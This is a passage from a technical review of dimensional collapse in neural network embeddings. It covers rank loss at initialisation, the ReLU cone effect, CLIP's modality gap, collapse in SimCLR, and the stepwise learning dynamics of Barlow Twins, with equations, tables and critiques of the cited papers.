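per layer. At γ = 1, this is three quarters of the increase in a plain network, so residual connections slow the loss of dimensions without stopping it. If γ shrinks with depth as 1/√L, the total increase is about 2/d for any large L, and the participation ratio levels off near d/3.

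| Layers L | Plain | Residual, γ = 1 | Residual, γ = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 293 | 293 |
| 7 | 64 | 82 | 194 |
| 15 | 32 | 42 | 182 |
| 31 | 16 | 21 | 176 |

*Participation ratio of a linear network of width 512 with evenly spread inputs.*

*Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output of a linear residual network with Gaussian weights and a fixed γ, rescaled to a fixed size, converges to a rank-one matrix as depth goes to infinity. In that limit, all inputs lie on a single line. Avoiding this with residual connections alone requires reducing γ as the network gets deeper.

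Batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate to a fixed variance across a batch of inputs, works without that adjustment. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that in linear networks with batch normalisation, the average rank over the layers is at least of order √d at any depth. The proof requires full-rank inputs, weights drawn symmetrically around zero and a small γ, although the bound also held in simulations without residual connections. For d = 512, √d is about 23, but the theorem gives only how this lower bound scales with d, not its exact value. Because batch normalisation leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, it keeps fewer dimensions than full whitening would.

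A low rank at initialisation can make a network hard to train. If the last hidden layer has rank one, the gradients for each output unit lie along the same line for every input, so they carry almost no information about how the inputs differ. Daneshmand and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 units per layer on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Networks deeper than about 10 layers learned almost nothing in 75 passes through the data unless they used batch normalisation, which let 32-layer networks train with only a small loss of accuracy.

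Batch normalisation changes much besides the rank, so Daneshmand and colleagues also changed the rank directly. They adjusted the weights of networks without batch normalisation to raise the participation ratio before training, and at large depths these networks learned faster than batch-normalised ones. When they initialised batch-normalised networks with only positive weights, the rank fell and the networks could no longer fit CIFAR-10. These experiments are good evidence that a network's state before training affects how well it learns. They are weaker evidence that the number of dimensions matters, because Daneshmand and colleagues compute the participation ratio without subtracting the mean. Positive weights push all outputs in a common direction, which lowers the uncentred ratio even if the outputs still vary in many directions.

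### The cone effect

ReLU layers push outputs in a common direction even when the weights are symmetric around zero. After a ReLU, no coordinate is negative, so no two outputs can point in opposite directions. For a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no added constants, two inputs of cosine similarity ρ produce outputs whose cosine similarity is

$$\kappa(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

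Two perpendicular inputs (ρ = 0) have a similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first layer. The similarity rises to 0.49 after the second layer, 0.60 after the third, and about 0.87 after the tenth.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the cone effect in *Mind the Gap*, because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone around one direction. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for two different images was 0.99. It was lower but still far from zero in trained networks, at 0.56 for a ResNet, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. The effect also appeared when the inputs were pure noise, which rules out the earlier explanation that it comes from the uneven frequencies of words in training text. Random networks without a nonlinear function showed little of it, but a two-layer network with a sigmoid as its nonlinear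 function reached an average similarity of 0.99.

Liang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU layer with random weights and biases increases the cosine similarity of two fixed vectors with high probability, as long as the two are not already too similar. The direction of the cone depends on the random weights. When they initialised the same network 25 times and fed it the same data, the outputs formed 25 separate clusters.

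The cone effect is about the mean of the vectors, while dimensional collapse is about how they spread around that mean. If all vectors have the same length and the average cosine similarity between different vectors is c, the squared length of the mean is about c times the squared length of a single vector. The remaining share, 1 − c, is variance around the mean, and the average similarity does not determine how many directions that variance occupies.

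For example, if vectors have variance 1 in each of 512 directions, adding the same vector of squared length 50,688 to all of them raises their average cosine similarity to 0.99. Their participation ratio is then 1.02 without centring, which looks like almost total collapse, but 512 after subtracting the mean. Conversely, points spread evenly on both sides of the origin along a single line have an average cosine similarity of 0 and a participation ratio of 1.

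Zhang and colleagues suggest that dimensional collapse explains the cone effect. In their account, all embeddings have nearly the same value in the collapsed directions, which makes their cosine similarities high. This holds only if the shared values are far from zero. For example, a flat disc centred on the origin has no variance in the direction perpendicular to it, but its points do not form a cone.

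Liang and colleagues also calculate that a cone with a similarity of 0.56 covers less than 1/2⁵¹² of the surface of a 512-dimensional sphere. We can infer little about the number of dimensions from that fraction, because even a very small cap on the sphere can extend in 511 directions.

The effect of ReLU on the centred spectrum changes with depth. With evenly spread inputs and a width of 512, a single random layer has a centred participation ratio (PR) of about 333 with ReLU and 256 without it, because ReLU bends the data and adds some variance in new directions. In deep networks the common direction dominates, and most units are either positive for all inputs or zero for all inputs. A layer then acts like a linear layer with half of its outputs missing, and 1/PR increases by about 2/d instead of 1/d. The cone effect can therefore speed up the loss of centred dimension in later layers, although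 it does not reduce that dimension directly.

### What attention changes

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, and so is the image encoder in the versions that Zhang and colleagues studied. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or square patches of an image, and gives each token a vector. Attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens in the same input.

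Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, repeated averaging makes the tokens of one input converge to the same vector. Apart from constant factors, each layer at least cubes the remaining difference between tokens once it is small, so a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and one billionth after two. Residual connections prevent this convergence by passing each token's vector through unchanged. The small networks between attention layers slow it down, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector separately, does not affect it.

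Residual connections only partly prevent collapse. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) studied random transformers in which every token gives equal weight to every other, a good approximation when the layers are wide. It found that even with residual connections, tokens become more alike with each layer and are identical in the limit of infinite depth. When the tokens are identical, the weights that control attention receive no gradient, so the network cannot begin to learn which tokens to attend to. Scaling the new part of each layer by 1/√L approximately preserves the angles between tokens, just as it protects the participation ratio in the table above. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) found that dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, also keeps the tokens of a random transformer apart.

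These results concern the tokens within one input, whereas the spectrum of CLIP's embeddings is computed from one vector per image or caption. If every token in an image converges to the average of its patches, all tokens of that image become identical, but two images with different averages still produce different embeddings.

The averaging could explain why the random CLIP had 25 dimensions for images and 230 for captions. In a random image encoder with nearly uniform attention, the output depends mainly on the average patch. The average patch of a photograph reflects mostly its overall brightness and colour, which vary along few directions. A caption's average is over word vectors, which are independent and random in an untrained model, so captions with different words differ in many directions. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to feed random noise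 to the image encoder and check whether the threshold dimension rises.

### The claim that training preserves a modality gap

Zhang and colleagues use the collapse at initialisation to explain the modality gap in trained CLIP models, which is the separation of images and captions into different regions of the embedding space. The gap is puzzling because CLIP's loss is lowest when each image has the same embedding as its caption. In a trained CLIP model, whose embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding.

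Zhang and colleagues begin with an untrained network, whose image embeddings vary in about 25 directions and caption embeddings in about 230. Together they vary in at most about 255 of the 512 dimensions. In the remaining directions, each encoder's output is almost constant. The two encoders have different random weights, so their constants differ, which creates a gap between the image and caption embeddings before training.

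They then argue that training cannot close it. Write xᵢ for the embedding of image i and yᵢ for that of its caption, in a batch of n pairs. The gradient of the loss with respect to xᵢ is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(y_j \mid x_i) + P(x_i \mid y_j)\big]\,(y_j - y_i)$$

Here P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the softmax probability of caption j given image i, and P(xᵢ | yⱼ) is the probability of image i given caption j. As in Jing and colleagues' argument about embeddings that lie in a plane, the gradient is a weighted sum of differences, here between captions, so it cannot move an image in a direction where all captions have the same value. Likewise, it cannot move a caption in a direction where all images have the same value. When both conditions hold in a direction, the gap in that direction does not change.

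Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on 1,000 artificial pairs in 512 dimensions. The images varied only in the first 25 coordinates and the captions only in the next 230. The remaining coordinates of each had random constant values, different for images and captions. The gap within the 257 coordinates that were constant for both fell from 0.99 to 0.82 after 200,000 steps of minimising the contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.07, but the variance in those coordinates was still zero. The researchers attribute the decrease mainly to the rescaling of all vectors to length 1, which shrinks the constant coordinates when others grow.

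If the argument is right, the gap should also be perpendicular to the directions in which the embeddings vary. Zhang and colleagues checked this in a trained CLIP by averaging the difference between image and caption embeddings over groups of 100 pairs. The average difference had a length of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and pointed in nearly the same direction in every group. Its cosine similarity to the differences between image embeddings averaged 0.00.

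### Where the argument is weak

The artificial test confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real encoders. Zhang and colleagues set the 257 coordinates to constants by hand, then moved each embedding freely as an independent vector. In a real untrained CLIP, the weak directions still contain up to 1% of the variance, so the gradient along them is small but not zero.

The encoders also share their weights across all inputs, so training cannot move one embedding without moving others. This makes little difference for the last layer of each CLIP encoder, a matrix W that turns an internal vector h into the embedding Wh. A gradient step on W moves each embedding by a weighted sum of the gradients on the embeddings in the batch, so before rescaling the movement stays in the directions covered by the argument.

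Because weights are shared, changes in earlier layers can break the rule that constant directions stay constant. If a step moves h against its own gradient, the embedding moves along WWᵀg, where g is the gradient on the embedding. For a random square Gaussian W, about half of the squared length of WWᵀg lies along g, and the rest spreads over all other directions. The gradient on a caption embedding lies mostly in the 25 or so directions in which images vary, so nearly half of the squared length of the movement would fall outside them. This movement could narrow the gap or widen it.

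In other experiments, networks trained on related losses gain rank during training. If the argument held exactly, however, training could never add dimensions to the joint space of images and captions.

A further problem is in the proof itself. For each caption, the softmax probabilities of all the images add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues also need the probabilities of a given image, summed over all captions, to add up to 1, and they obtain this by assuming that every image and every caption is equally likely. The softmax does not ensure it. Write sᵢ for that sum. Without the assumption, the gradient has an extra term:

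$$-\frac{1-s_i}{2n\tau}\,y_i$$

The term is proportional to the caption embedding, including its constant coordinates, so it moves images along the gap. An image that is close to many captions might have sᵢ = 1.5, and the term pushes it away from its caption. An image with sᵢ = 0.5 moves towards its caption. The sums sᵢ average exactly 1 over the batch, so some images move away from their captions while others move towards them.

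### Rival explanations of the gap

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, used this extra term to build counterexamples to the collapse explanation, showing that low dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In one, the images and captions started as two compact clusters with equal variance in every direction, so neither had collapsed, but minimising the loss still left a gap. In another, the images lay exactly on one line and the captions on another, so both had collapsed completely. At first, the extra term pushed points near the middle of each line away from the other line more strongly than points at the ends. This bent the lines, and training ended with images and captions perfectly aligned.

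Their own explanation starts from the cone effect. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, the image and caption clusters were much farther apart than the points within each cluster. They prove that when the clusters are tight and far apart, the early gradients mainly reduce each cluster's variance along the line joining them. Once that variance has vanished and the sums sᵢ have settled near 1, the gradient along the gap is zero and training aligns the points only in the other directions. This last step is essentially the same as Zhang and colleagues' argument, except that the constant direction arises during training instead of being there from the start. The counterexamples and simulations use free vectors in a few dimensions, or 64 at most, so they share the main weakness of the original test.

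Experiments with real encoders show that training can also create a gap. Liang and colleagues trained two small CLIP models from scratch on MS-COCO at a temperature of 0.01. One had an ordinary random start, and the other started with its caption embeddings rotated to lie almost on top of the image embeddings. The second model's gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training. This was only 57% of the ordinary model's final gap, which suggests that both the initial separation and the loss contribute.

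*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the differences between the two kinds of data and between the initial weights, and a gap still appeared. The paper proposes the name "contrastive gap" because the cause seems to be contrastive training rather than the mixing of images with text.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran a similar experiment at 14 temperatures. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on altered views of the same handwritten digits, so the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start. After training at a temperature of 0.01, the average embeddings of the two encoders were 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could identify which encoder had produced any embedding. At 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07.

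| Experiment | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, artificial vectors, constant coordinates only | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues, gap removed at the start | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, identical encoders, temperature 0.01 | about 0 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, identical encoders, temperature 0.09 | about 0 | 0.07 |

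Mager and colleagues attribute the dependence on temperature to the pairs that the model gets wrong. At a low temperature τ, the loss for an image whose closest caption is the wrong one is roughly the difference between the two similarities divided by τ, so even small errors produce a large loss. If the encoders cannot correct the ranking, they can still lower the loss by making all the similarities nearly equal, for example by squeezing the captions into a tight cluster away from the images. A single encoder that produces both sets of vectors cannot move them apart independently. The explanation agrees with a simulation by Liang and colleagues, in which a gap lowered the loss only when the temperature was low and some pairs were mismatched.

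To test the explanation, Mager and colleagues replaced some of the negatives from the other encoder with negatives from the same one, so that moving the two encoders' embeddings apart no longer lowered the loss. When they fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on MS-COCO, replacing 1% of the negatives reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 54.0%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 closed the gap almost completely but reduced accuracy to 15.5%. The size of the gap is a poor guide to quality, because these two ways of shrinking it had opposite effects on accuracy.

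Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) again attributes it to dimensional collapse, but does not say what causes the collapse. Others propose that the gap arises because captions contain less information than images. Chowers and colleagues dispute this with a small example in which two images share one caption and the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. The experiments with identical encoders show that a gap can form without different starting points. It is still unclear whether low dimension enlarges the gap in ordinary CLIP models, because neither Liang and colleagues nor Mager and colleagues varied the initial dimension while holding the initial gap fixed.

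The effect of the gap depends on how the embeddings are used. Adding a constant vector perpendicular to all the captions changes every caption's distance to a given image in the same way, so the nearest caption stays the same. Chowers and colleagues used this method to close part of the gap in several trained models. Classification accuracy did not change, and the predictions became less sensitive to noise in the embeddings.

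The gap hurts performance more when a model trained on one kind of embedding has to work with the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a captioning model on text embeddings alone and then gave it image embeddings. It scored 13.0 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. Subtracting the mean from each kind of embedding raised the score to 25.2, and adding random noise to the text embeddings during training raised it further, to 93.3.

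## SimCLR on ImageNet: how training loses dimensions

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with a ResNet-50 encoder, a two-layer projector and batches of 4,096 images. They then ran ImageNet's validation images through the trained network and computed the covariance matrix of the 128-dimensional embeddings. On a logarithmic plot, several of the matrix's smallest singular values drop to nearly zero. The validation set has 50,000 images, so the drop is not due to a small sample.

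Hua and colleagues had reported dimensional collapse earlier in 2021, but in networks trained without negative pairs. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Jing and colleagues with first showing that it can also happen with negative pairs, which one might expect to make the embeddings fill the space.

The plot shows only the end of training, and a random network can start with few effective dimensions, so we can't tell from the plot alone whether training removed directions or never developed them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tracked the effective rank throughout training in their small-scale experiments. Contrastive runs started at a higher rank than runs without negatives, but the rank did not settle until the researchers added an explicit penalty on collapse.

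Jing and colleagues propose two causes of dimensional collapse, derived for linear networks. One is augmentation that varies the inputs more than the data themselves vary. The other is implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to converge to certain solutions, here low-rank ones, even though no term in the loss favours them.

### Strong augmentation

Let the encoder be a single matrix W, so that the embedding of an input x is z = Wx, and let augmentation add random noise to x. Jing and colleagues use InfoNCE with squared distances, without a temperature and without rescaling the embeddings to length 1:

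$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{-|z_i - z_i'|^2/2}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-|z_i - z_j|^2/2} + e^{-|z_i - z_i'|^2/2}}$$

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the embeddings of two views of input i. The softmax probability of candidate j is αᵢⱼ, and that of the true partner is αᵢᵢ.

The differences between embeddings that make up the gradient are each W times a difference between inputs, so W factors out of the whole gradient. With very small training steps, W changes according to

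$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T - \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^T$$

The first sum measures how much separate inputs differ, giving more weight to pairs that have similar embeddings. The second measures how much two views of the same input differ. For each i, the probabilities add up to 1, so the two sums carry the same total weight. X therefore has a negative eigenvalue when two views of one input differ more along some direction than two separate inputs do.

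If X stays fixed, the solution is

$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$$

Training multiplies the network's response along an eigenvector of X by e^(μt), where μ is the eigenvalue. By t = 10, the response has grown 148-fold where μ = 0.5 and shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size where μ = −0.5. A direction to which W no longer responds contributes no variance to the embeddings.

Jing and colleagues checked this with a 16 × 16 weight matrix. The data were Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, and the augmentation added noise of variance k to 8 of the 16 coordinates. When k was large, some of the matrix's singular values vanished after training.

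### When the noise cancels

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, dispute this derivation and show that plain InfoNCE does not collapse in such a setting. The disagreement is about whether the differences between images also contain noise.

SimCLR augments every image in the batch. Suppose that, in some direction, clean images have variance a and augmentation adds noise with variance c. The average squared difference is then 2c between two views of the same image and 2a + 2c between views of two different images. If all pairs have equal weight, subtracting the first from the second leaves 2a, which cannot be negative however strong the noise is.

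In Jing and colleagues' experiment, the covariance of the differences between images is the identity matrix for every k. This would fit a set-up that adds noise to only one view of each image. The average squared difference is then 2a between images and c between views, so the direction shrinks once c exceeds 2a.

In *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, Tian (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming equal weights. As the batch grows, the matrix that corresponds to X approaches a sum of ordinary covariance matrices, each computed after averaging over all views of an image. Such a sum has no negative eigenvalues. The proof assumes that the pair weights depend on the clean images, but InfoNCE computes them from augmented views.

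Strong augmentation can still reduce the measured dimension. For Gaussian data and noise, Ziyin and colleagues expand the loss for small weights and solve for its minimum. When the network has enough outputs, the variance of clean images along a direction of the embedding is

$$\frac{a^2}{2(a+c)^2}$$

This is zero only if a is zero, but if a = 1 and c = 10, it is 121 times smaller than without noise. In a 16-dimensional example with this noise in half the directions, the rank would be 16 and the 99% threshold dimension 8, so whether the embeddings have collapsed would depend on the measure.

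Rescaling the embeddings to a fixed length, as SimCLR does, makes true collapse possible again. Ziyin and colleagues model this as a constraint on the average squared length, so directions compete for a limited total. For a length of 1 and a temperature of 1, a direction survives only if

$$\frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i} > \bar{r} - \frac{2}{m}$$

where m is the number of surviving directions and r̄ is the average of the left-hand side over them. With 128 directions of equal data variance and noise in half of them, the noisy ones disappear once the noise variance passes about 3% of the data variance. At a temperature of 1, the loss gains little from using many directions, so even a small handicap is enough. The formula comes from an expansion that is accurate only when distances are small relative to the temperature, so it does not give a threshold for SimCLR at 0.1. In simulations with rescaled embeddings,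 Ziyin and colleagues did find that the smallest singular values vanished at noise levels well below the data variance.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also removes every direction whose data variance is below the penalty's strength γ in the same model, even without augmentation.

Ziyin and colleagues also derive a collapse condition for what they call SimCLR's loss, but their denominator omits the positive pair, which Chen and colleagues' published formula includes. The condition also requires the noise variance to exceed the data variance by a factor as large as the number of training images, so it could hardly apply to ImageNet.

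### Augmentation strength in real networks

Experiments with real networks support a link between augmentation and rank. In *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. They used a ResNet-18 encoder with 512 outputs and a linear projector with 128. At the strongest of three augmentation settings, a random crop could keep as little as 8% of the image, compared with at least 90% at the weakest, and the colour changes were ten times stronger.

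Stronger augmentation lowered the rank of the projector's weight matrix. The encoder's output kept a numerical rank of about 512 at every augmentation strength, and its accuracy was highest with the strongest augmentation, when the projector had collapsed the most.

Cosentino and colleagues explain the loss of rank using vectors at the encoder's output, without assuming that the encoder is linear. For each image, v is the second view's representation minus the first's. If a linear projector maps every v to zero, each image's two embeddings point the same way. The more directions the vectors v span, the more directions the projector has to discard. This argument covers only the pull between positive pairs, which the push from negatives opposes, so it does not predict a final rank.

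Weaker augmentation would keep more of the projector's rank, but it can hurt performance on later tasks. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that weak augmentation leaves the representations of images from the same class isolated from one another, while very strong augmentation mixes the classes, and that both extremes lowered performance.

### Implicit regularisation

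Jing and colleagues found that dimensions can also disappear when augmentation is weak and X has only positive eigenvalues. This requires at least two layers. Let the embedding be z = W₂W₁x, where both matrices are square. The same calculation as before gives

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T W_2 W_1 X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2 W_1 X W_1^T$$

W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ therefore change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant throughout training. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible relative to the two products, which become nearly equal. The output directions of W₁ then coincide with the input directions of W₂, in matching order of strength. Jing and colleagues call this alignment.

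Once the layers are aligned, each direction k has one singular value in each layer, and the pair evolves separately from the others:

$$\frac{d\sigma_1^k}{dt} = \sigma_1^k\,(\sigma_2^k)^2\,x_k, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2^k}{dt} = \sigma_2^k\,(\sigma_1^k)^2\,x_k$$

Here xₖ is the strength of X along the input direction for k. Each singular value grows in proportion to itself times the square of the other value in its pair, so large pairs grow much faster than small ones, even if X is the same in every direction.

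For example, let X be the identity matrix and let the two layers start with equal singular values. Both equations become dσ/dt = σ³, and the solution is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma(0)^2} - 2t$$

A singular value σ that starts at 0.2 grows to 1.0 by t = 12, as 1/σ² falls from 25 to 1. One that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.115 in the same time, as 1/σ² falls from 100 to 76. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the variance of the embedding along each direction is σ⁴, because each of the two layers scales the signal by σ and variance grows with the square of the scale. The ratio between the two variances rises from 16 to about 5,800.

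The next table extends the example to a 16-dimensional embedding, with eight directions starting at 0.2 and eight at 0.1.

| | t = 0 | t = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger singular value in each layer | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weaker singular value in each layer | 0.1 | 0.115 |
| Ratio of embedding variances | 16 | 5,776 |
| Rank | 16 | 16 |
| Threshold dimension, 99% | 15 | 8 |
| RankMe | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 9.0 | 8.0 |

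The rank is still 16 and the weak directions have not shrunk, but the other directions have grown so much that the weak ones now account for almost none of the variance. The participation ratio barely changes because it already gave the weak directions little weight at the start.

With a single layer and the same X, every singular value grows as eᵗ, so the ratio of embedding variances stays at 4. Adding layers makes the gap widen faster. If equal layers multiply to a total strength s, then s grows at a rate proportional to s for one layer, s² for two and s^(7/3) for three.

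Jing and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small networks with 16 × 16 matrices. In a two-layer network, the smallest few singular values of each matrix and of the embedding covariance stayed far below the rest. Adding layers increased the number of collapsed dimensions, and inserting ReLUs between the layers produced a similar collapse. They then used the result to design DirectCLR, a version of SimCLR without a trainable projector.

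### The assumptions behind both derivations

Both derivations assume linear layers, very small training steps, no momentum, and no weight decay. They also omit the rescaling of embeddings to length 1 that SimCLR applies before the loss.

The explicit solutions also assume that X stays fixed, but X contains the softmax probabilities, which depend on W. As the network learns to pick out partners, αᵢᵢ approaches 1 and both sums in X shrink, so the singular values grow more slowly. With X fixed, the stronger singular value in the worked example would become infinite at t = 12.5, which is impossible in a real network.

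Jing and colleagues' proof of alignment also has weak points. They show that the weights keep growing and conclude that this growth has no limit, which follows only if X does not shrink too quickly. The constant difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ is negligible only relative to large singular values, so the alignment is least certain for the weak directions, which are the ones that collapse.

Jing and colleagues did not vary the augmentation strength or the depth in their ImageNet run to see how the spectrum changes. Manna and colleagues criticize this, noting that the evidence for the causes of collapse comes from toy examples. The derivations do not predict how many of the 128 dimensions should collapse, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the encoder.

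### Whether low rank is where training ends

Later theory has strengthened the case for implicit regularisation in linear networks and weakened it for nonlinear ones. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) analyses linear networks of any depth. It proves that a gradient step on InfoNCE is the same as a step that increases the spread between different inputs and reduces the spread between views, with the softmax weights held constant during the step. If the softmax weights stay constant throughout and each layer's weight matrix keeps a fixed norm, almost every local optimum is a network whose output varies along a single direction. In a simulation with five layers, the largest singular value of each layer converged to 1 and the second largest decayed to 0. The derivation of Jing and colleagues does not fix the norm. Fixing it makes the collapse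 more severe in this case, because directions that grow more slowly than the largest one also shrink.

The result depends on constant softmax weights. In actual training, when the embeddings of two different images move close together, the pair gets a larger weight, which pushes them apart again. Ziyin and colleagues include this effect in their expansion of the loss and find that, for a linear encoder, every local minimum has the highest rank that the data and the number of outputs allow. Low-rank solutions still exist, but as saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. On this account, training may stay at low rank for a long time because the gradient near a saddle point is small, but it does not end there.

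Nonlinear layers give the network other ways to keep several directions. Tian shows that in a one-layer linear network with constant weights, all units converge to the same strongest direction, wherever they start. With ReLUs, different units can settle on different patterns in the data. In one model, where inputs are sums of independent patterns, a unit can settle on a pattern that occurs in fewer than about 38% of inputs, so a wide network with many random starting points can collect many patterns. Dimensions still collapsed in the ReLU experiment of Jing and colleagues, but its layers had only 16 units, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

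Evidence from methods without negatives is mixed. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained networks on ImageNet with SimSiam, which uses only positive pairs. A ResNet-34 reached 16.8% accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 30.0% for the shallower ResNet-18, which is consistent with the idea that depth encourages collapse. But they also found that networks collapse when they are too small for the dataset, which implicit regularisation does not predict.

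### Large steps and poor minima

Large training steps may also cause collapse, a possibility the derivations above exclude by assuming very small steps. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) reports a simulation of 50 points in 50 dimensions under InfoNCE. At a learning rate of 1, the points collapsed onto a single line because the push from the negatives overshot and shifted the average of all the points. Points on a line through the origin cannot leave it, just as embeddings in a plane cannot leave the plane, and rescaling them to length 1 cancels any movement along the line. Ziyin and colleagues had already suggested that large learning rates and small batches could stall training at the low-rank saddle points. The simulation moves free points instead of training a network, so it does not show how large a step would cause the same collapse in SimCLR.

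Calder and Lee (2025), in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, argue that the loss alone cannot determine what a network learns. They allow the encoder to be any function from images to points on the sphere, not just a linear one. They prove that if the function sends every image, however augmented, to one of K symmetrically arranged points, the gradient of the loss is zero regardless of which images share a point. The grouping therefore need not reflect the images' content. With K = 10, the embeddings would vary along at most 9 of the 128 dimensions.

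They also conclude that these arrangements are local minima, which would contradict what happens with linear encoders, where only full-rank solutions are stable. But their proof covers only changes that move all the images at one point together. It leaves out changes that split those images apart, which is how the embeddings could gain dimensions. In experiments on shapes, images, text and differential equations, Calder and Lee found that networks did separate the data into meaningful clusters. Each time, a quantity they compute from the network's gradients rose sharply before the separation.

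Some of the lost dimensions may also be unnecessary. In *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) study the score that minimises the contrastive loss. This score is the logarithm of how much more often two inputs occur as a pair than they would by chance. If it has rank K as a function of the two inputs, encoders with K outputs can reproduce it exactly. For real data, the score may not have finite rank, but when its singular values fall quickly, a few dimensions are enough to come close to the optimum. A spectrum like SimCLR's could therefore partly reflect the pairs in the training data, not only a failure of training.

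## Dimensions learned one at a time

Ziyin and colleagues' analysis suggested that the rank may stay low for part of training and then increase. If so, a low effective dimension may only mean that the measurement came too early. The clearest evidence comes from a model of a related method, Barlow Twins, in which the embeddings gain dimensions one at a time.

Barlow Twins uses positive pairs but no negative ones. It computes the matrix C of correlations between the embedding coordinates of one view and those of the other, and trains the network to bring C close to the identity matrix. Pushing the diagonal entries toward 1 makes the two views agree, and pushing the other entries toward 0 keeps the coordinates from duplicating each other.

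### The linear model

Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), from an AI research company, solves the training of a linear version exactly. The encoder is a single matrix W with d rows, and the loss is the sum of the squared entries of C − I. For centred inputs x and x′, two views of the same image,

$$C = W\,\Gamma\,W^T, \qquad \Gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[x\,x'^T + x'\,x^T\big]$$

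The matrix Γ depends only on the data and the augmentations. Its eigenvalue γₖ is the covariance between the two views along the k-th eigenvector. This covariance is large when images vary a lot along that direction and augmentation causes little change along it, and zero when the two views are uncorrelated along it.

With very small training steps, W changes according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -4\,(C - I)\,W\,\Gamma$$

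While W is still tiny, C is negligible and W grows as W(0)e^(4Γt), the same kind of exponential growth as in Jing and colleagues' one-layer model. The eigenvectors of Γ with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate. Each of them, called a mode, then grows independently. If W stretches mode k by a factor sₖ, the corresponding eigenvalue of C is λₖ = γₖsₖ², and it follows

$$\frac{d\lambda_k}{dt} = 8\gamma_k\,\lambda_k(1-\lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \big(1/\lambda_k(0) - 1\big)\,e^{-8\gamma_k t}}$$

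This is an S-shaped curve. The eigenvalue stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at 1. It reaches one half at

$$t_k \approx \frac{1}{8\gamma_k}\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma_k\,s_k(0)^2}$$

The network learns the d strongest modes in order of γ. These use all d embedding directions, so it never learns the rest. When augmentation changes the inputs only a little, C is nearly the covariance matrix of the embeddings, so its eigenvalues are nearly the spectrum.

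### When a weak mode appears

Suppose two modes have γ = 1 and γ = 0.1, and W initially stretches both by 0.001. The first starts at an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ and appears at t = 13.8/8, or about 1.7. The second starts at 10⁻⁷ and appears at t = 16.1/0.8, or about 20.1. Its γ is ten times smaller, but it appears almost twelve times later because it also starts from a lower eigenvalue.

At t = 10, the weak mode has grown about 3,000-fold but holds only 0.03% of the variance. The threshold dimension at 99% is 1, and the participation ratio is 1.00. Both measures correctly describe the embeddings at that moment, but neither shows that the second dimension is emerging.

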